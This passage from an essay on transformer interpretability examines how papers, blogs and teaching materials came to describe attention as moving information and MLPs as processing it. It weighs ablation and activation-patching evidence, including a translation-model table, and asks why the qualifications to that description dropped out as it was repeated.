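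Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use the division in a philosophical argument. They hold that understanding consists largely in grasping connections, and argue that language models have something comparable, partly because MLPs connect a feature such as "cat" to related ones such as "mammal" and "furriness". Attention heads, which they call routers, supply the context.

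They restore the missing qualifications in footnotes and in a later section. In one footnote, they concede that a head also transforms information in place, through its value and output projections. In another, they note that the dot product and the softmax make attention non-linear, and selective much as an MLP's activation function is. In their section on facts, they add that heads recall information while routing it. These qualifications do little to weaken the argument about understanding, which requires the model to make the connections but doesn't depend on which sublayer makes them.

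They also write that a layer only adds to the information in the residual stream, without erasing or distorting what earlier layers put there. This is harder to defend, because in the four-layer model that Janiak and colleagues examined, later heads removed about 90% of what an earlier head had written.

### Premise or result

A research paper's measurements count as evidence for the division only if the paper derives the division from them, rather than assuming it to interpret them.

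*One Wide Feedforward is All You Need* (2023) assumes no more than the definitions allow. Its abstract describes attention as capturing dependencies between words, and the MLP as a non-linear transformation of each token separately. The experiments then test how much the MLPs contribute, by training English–German translation models with some or all of them removed:

| MLPs in the model | BLEU | Parameters |
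|---|---|---|
| In every layer | 35.6 | 228M |
| None in the decoder | 35.2 | 178M |
| None in the encoder | 34.7 | 178M |
| None at all | 33.5 | 127M |
| One wide MLP shared by all encoder layers, none in the decoder | 36.5 | 228M |

The encoder reads the English sentence and the decoder writes the German translation. A model with no MLPs lost 2.1 points, and some of that loss may come from having 44% fewer parameters. Sharing attention weights between layers, by contrast, lowered accuracy significantly. MLPs probably don't do all the transforming, since the model without them could still translate. The result may not carry over to other tasks, because a language model that Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained without MLPs in 2019 performed poorly.

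Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) present the division as a tentative result in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on chains of additions and subtractions modulo 23, such as "a=1+4, d=5-a, c=1+d", where the model must give the value of the last variable without writing out the steps. With the steps in order, the model was always right on chains of the same length as those in training, and right nearly 90% of the time on chains two steps longer.

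To find out how the model did this, Lin and colleagues changed a number in the problem, ran the model again, and copied activations from that run into the original one. Replacing attention outputs had the largest effect in the middle layers, and replacing MLP outputs had the largest effect in the early and final layers. As "a possible explanation", they suggested that early MLPs strengthen the features of the numbers and operators, attention passes intermediate results along, and the last MLPs raise the probability of the right answer.

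None of the three stages in this explanation is described as adding 1 and 4, though the model must do so somewhere. The middle attention layers could be doing part of the addition, as the heads did in the modular addition model that Nanda and colleagues analysed in 2023. Copying activations, like causal tracing, can't distinguish a sublayer that computes a result from one that only passes it on.

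Lin and colleagues also limited how far back each token could attend. Each step takes up six tokens, and the model could no longer solve the problems with a window of six. Accuracy recovered quickly as the window widened. This confirms that the model uses results from the previous step. But given the isolation claim, those results could only have arrived through attention, whether or not attention also changes them.

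In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, dated 1 December 2026, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa use the division as both premise and result. They first interpret the two sublayers based on their form. They write attention schematically as $P(X)X$, where $X$ is the table of vectors and $P(X)$ is the attention pattern. They acknowledge that this omits the value and output matrices, but it is also the only case in which a head would move vectors without changing them. From this form, and because an MLP works on each position separately, they conclude that attention reorganises the sequence and selects a direction, while the MLP refines each position locally.

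They then test this on Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model, and present results for two prompts. In one test, they remove the attention outputs at every position except the last, from a chosen layer onwards. The later they start, the less the predictions at the positions they examine tend to change. Nishikawa and colleagues take this as a sign that attention contributes little from that point on. But a later start also removes attention from fewer layers, and starting after the last layer would remove nothing. The effect therefore has to shrink to zero for any kind of sublayer, even one that contributes equally at every depth.

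The other test compares the two sublayers directly. When Nishikawa and colleagues removed all MLP outputs from an early layer onwards, the token that the model had originally ranked first fell by several orders of magnitude in rank. Removing attention outputs instead had a comparatively small effect. This is evidence that this model's predictions depend more on its MLPs than on its attention. It doesn't show whether either sublayer moves or transforms information, because removing attention removes both the moving and any transforming that the heads do. Nishikawa and colleagues also warn that such removals may push the vectors outside their usual range. That may partly explain why the damage is so much greater than in the translation models, which were trained without MLPs from the start.

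They describe their conclusion as an interpretation that is "not intended as an exclusive decomposition" of the two functions.

### The wordings side by side

The table gives the central wording of each text, the claims that it makes or implies, and any qualification elsewhere in the same text.

| Text | Date | Wording | Claims | Source given for it | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta Magazine | April 2022 | "an ability unique to attention heads" | isolation | Anthropic's research | heads also look up associations |
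| Arora | December 2022 | "MLPs do not move information around" | all four, storage tentatively | none | some of it "may be pure speculation" |
| Nanda | late 2022 or after | "attention is used to move information between positions, MLP to process it" | isolation, routing-only, computation | the 2021 framework, for the models | "one of the main functions" |
| Karpathy | January 2023 | "attention as communication" | routing-only, loosely | none | none in the chapter title |
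| *One Wide Feedforward is All You Need* | 2023 | "the FFN nonlinearly transforms each input token independently" | isolation | none | none needed |
| Ferrando and colleagues | May 2024 | "gathers information from those, and finally writes it to the current residual stream" | routing-only, storage | Elhage, Kobayashi and Geva, with colleagues | OV matrix in the formula |
| Lin and colleagues | 2025 | "Attention mechanism propagates intermediate results, and MLP modules enhance features" | routing-only, computation | their own experiment | "a possible explanation" |
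| Beckmann and Queloz | 2025 | "The fundamental job of an attention head is to retrieve relevant information" | all four | Geva and others, for recall | footnotes and a later section |
| Nishikawa and colleagues | December 2026 | "Self-Attention primarily mediates sequence-level reorganization and context integration" | isolation, routing-only, computation | their own experiment and earlier work | not an exclusive division |
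| Oakland University | undated | "this is where "thinking" happens!" | isolation, computation | none | none |
| *the transformer block* | undated | "you can think of it as a storage" | storage | none | offered as an intuition |

How fully a text qualifies the description seems to depend more on the kind of text than on the year. The plainest statements are in teaching material. Longer works usually include the qualification, but in a formula, a footnote or another section, so anyone who quotes only the main sentence will omit it. The dated texts don't steadily drop their qualifications over time. Some of the fullest come from 2025 and 2026, and in 2025 Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that attention both moves and processes information.

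Small changes in wording accumulated as the 2021 statement that moving information is the "fundamental action" of attention heads was repeated. The Quanta article described moving information as an "ability". Nanda described it as one function among several, which is weaker than the original, but called it the head's "job" in his Eiffel Tower example. Beckmann and Queloz called it the "fundamental job". An undated *Glossary* of interpretability terms defines attention itself as a mechanism that "routes information between positions".

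Saying that a head moves information leaves open that it does other things too. Calling this the head's job suggests that it is the head's purpose and that other components do the other work. Defining a head as something that routes information turns an observation about trained heads into a stipulation, which no experiment can count against.

These sources are listed by date, and it is not proven that the later ones took the description from the earlier ones. Beckmann and Queloz cite the 2021 framework for the residual stream, and they say a video by Grant Sanderson of 3Blue1Brown inspired one of their examples of attention. They give no source for the sentence about the fundamental job.

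### Why the qualifications fell away

One likely reason the description was repeated is that it appears alongside a true claim, that the MLP processes each token independently, which makes it more credible. The Oakland page states this claim and concludes that the MLP is therefore where the thinking happens. A student who checks the claim about independence will find it correct, since it follows from the definition. Nishikawa and colleagues explicitly give the MLP's independence across positions as their motive for interpreting it as local refinement. Their paper documents this reasoning in one case, and it is an inference that the same reasoning persuaded other writers.

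Some writers also argue explicitly from size. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that heads transform information too, but regard MLPs as the main place where this happens because MLPs have larger projections and more than two thirds of the parameters. Arora cites the MLPs' share of the arithmetic. Neither figure measures what a trained model uses its MLPs for.

Researchers also found attention easier to analyse. *One Wide Feedforward is All You Need* describes the role of attention as "relatively well understood" and that of the MLP as "under-explored", and Arora calls MLPs "annoying as hell to make sense of". Elhage and colleagues had left MLPs out of their models partly for this reason. Nanda's glossary gives a more positive reason for leaving them out. Since attention moves information and MLPs process it, attention-only models are useful for studying how information moves.

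This difficulty may have affected the wording. When researchers can trace what heads move but can't tell what MLPs do, "processing" is a convenient name for whatever remains unexplained, and it can easily be mistaken for a finding. No one in these texts describes making that mistake, so this part of the explanation is an inference.

Finally, the phrase is useful in teaching. It gives beginners one verb for each sublayer and correctly explains why an induction head needs two layers. Nanda, Arora and the DeepLearning.AI instructor all present it as an intuition, and Nanda warns, about the normalisation step, that "this kind of intuition can easily be total BS". But a lecture note or one-line definition can easily omit "intuitively", and the phrase then reads like a fact about transformers. None of these writers tested how their readers understood it.
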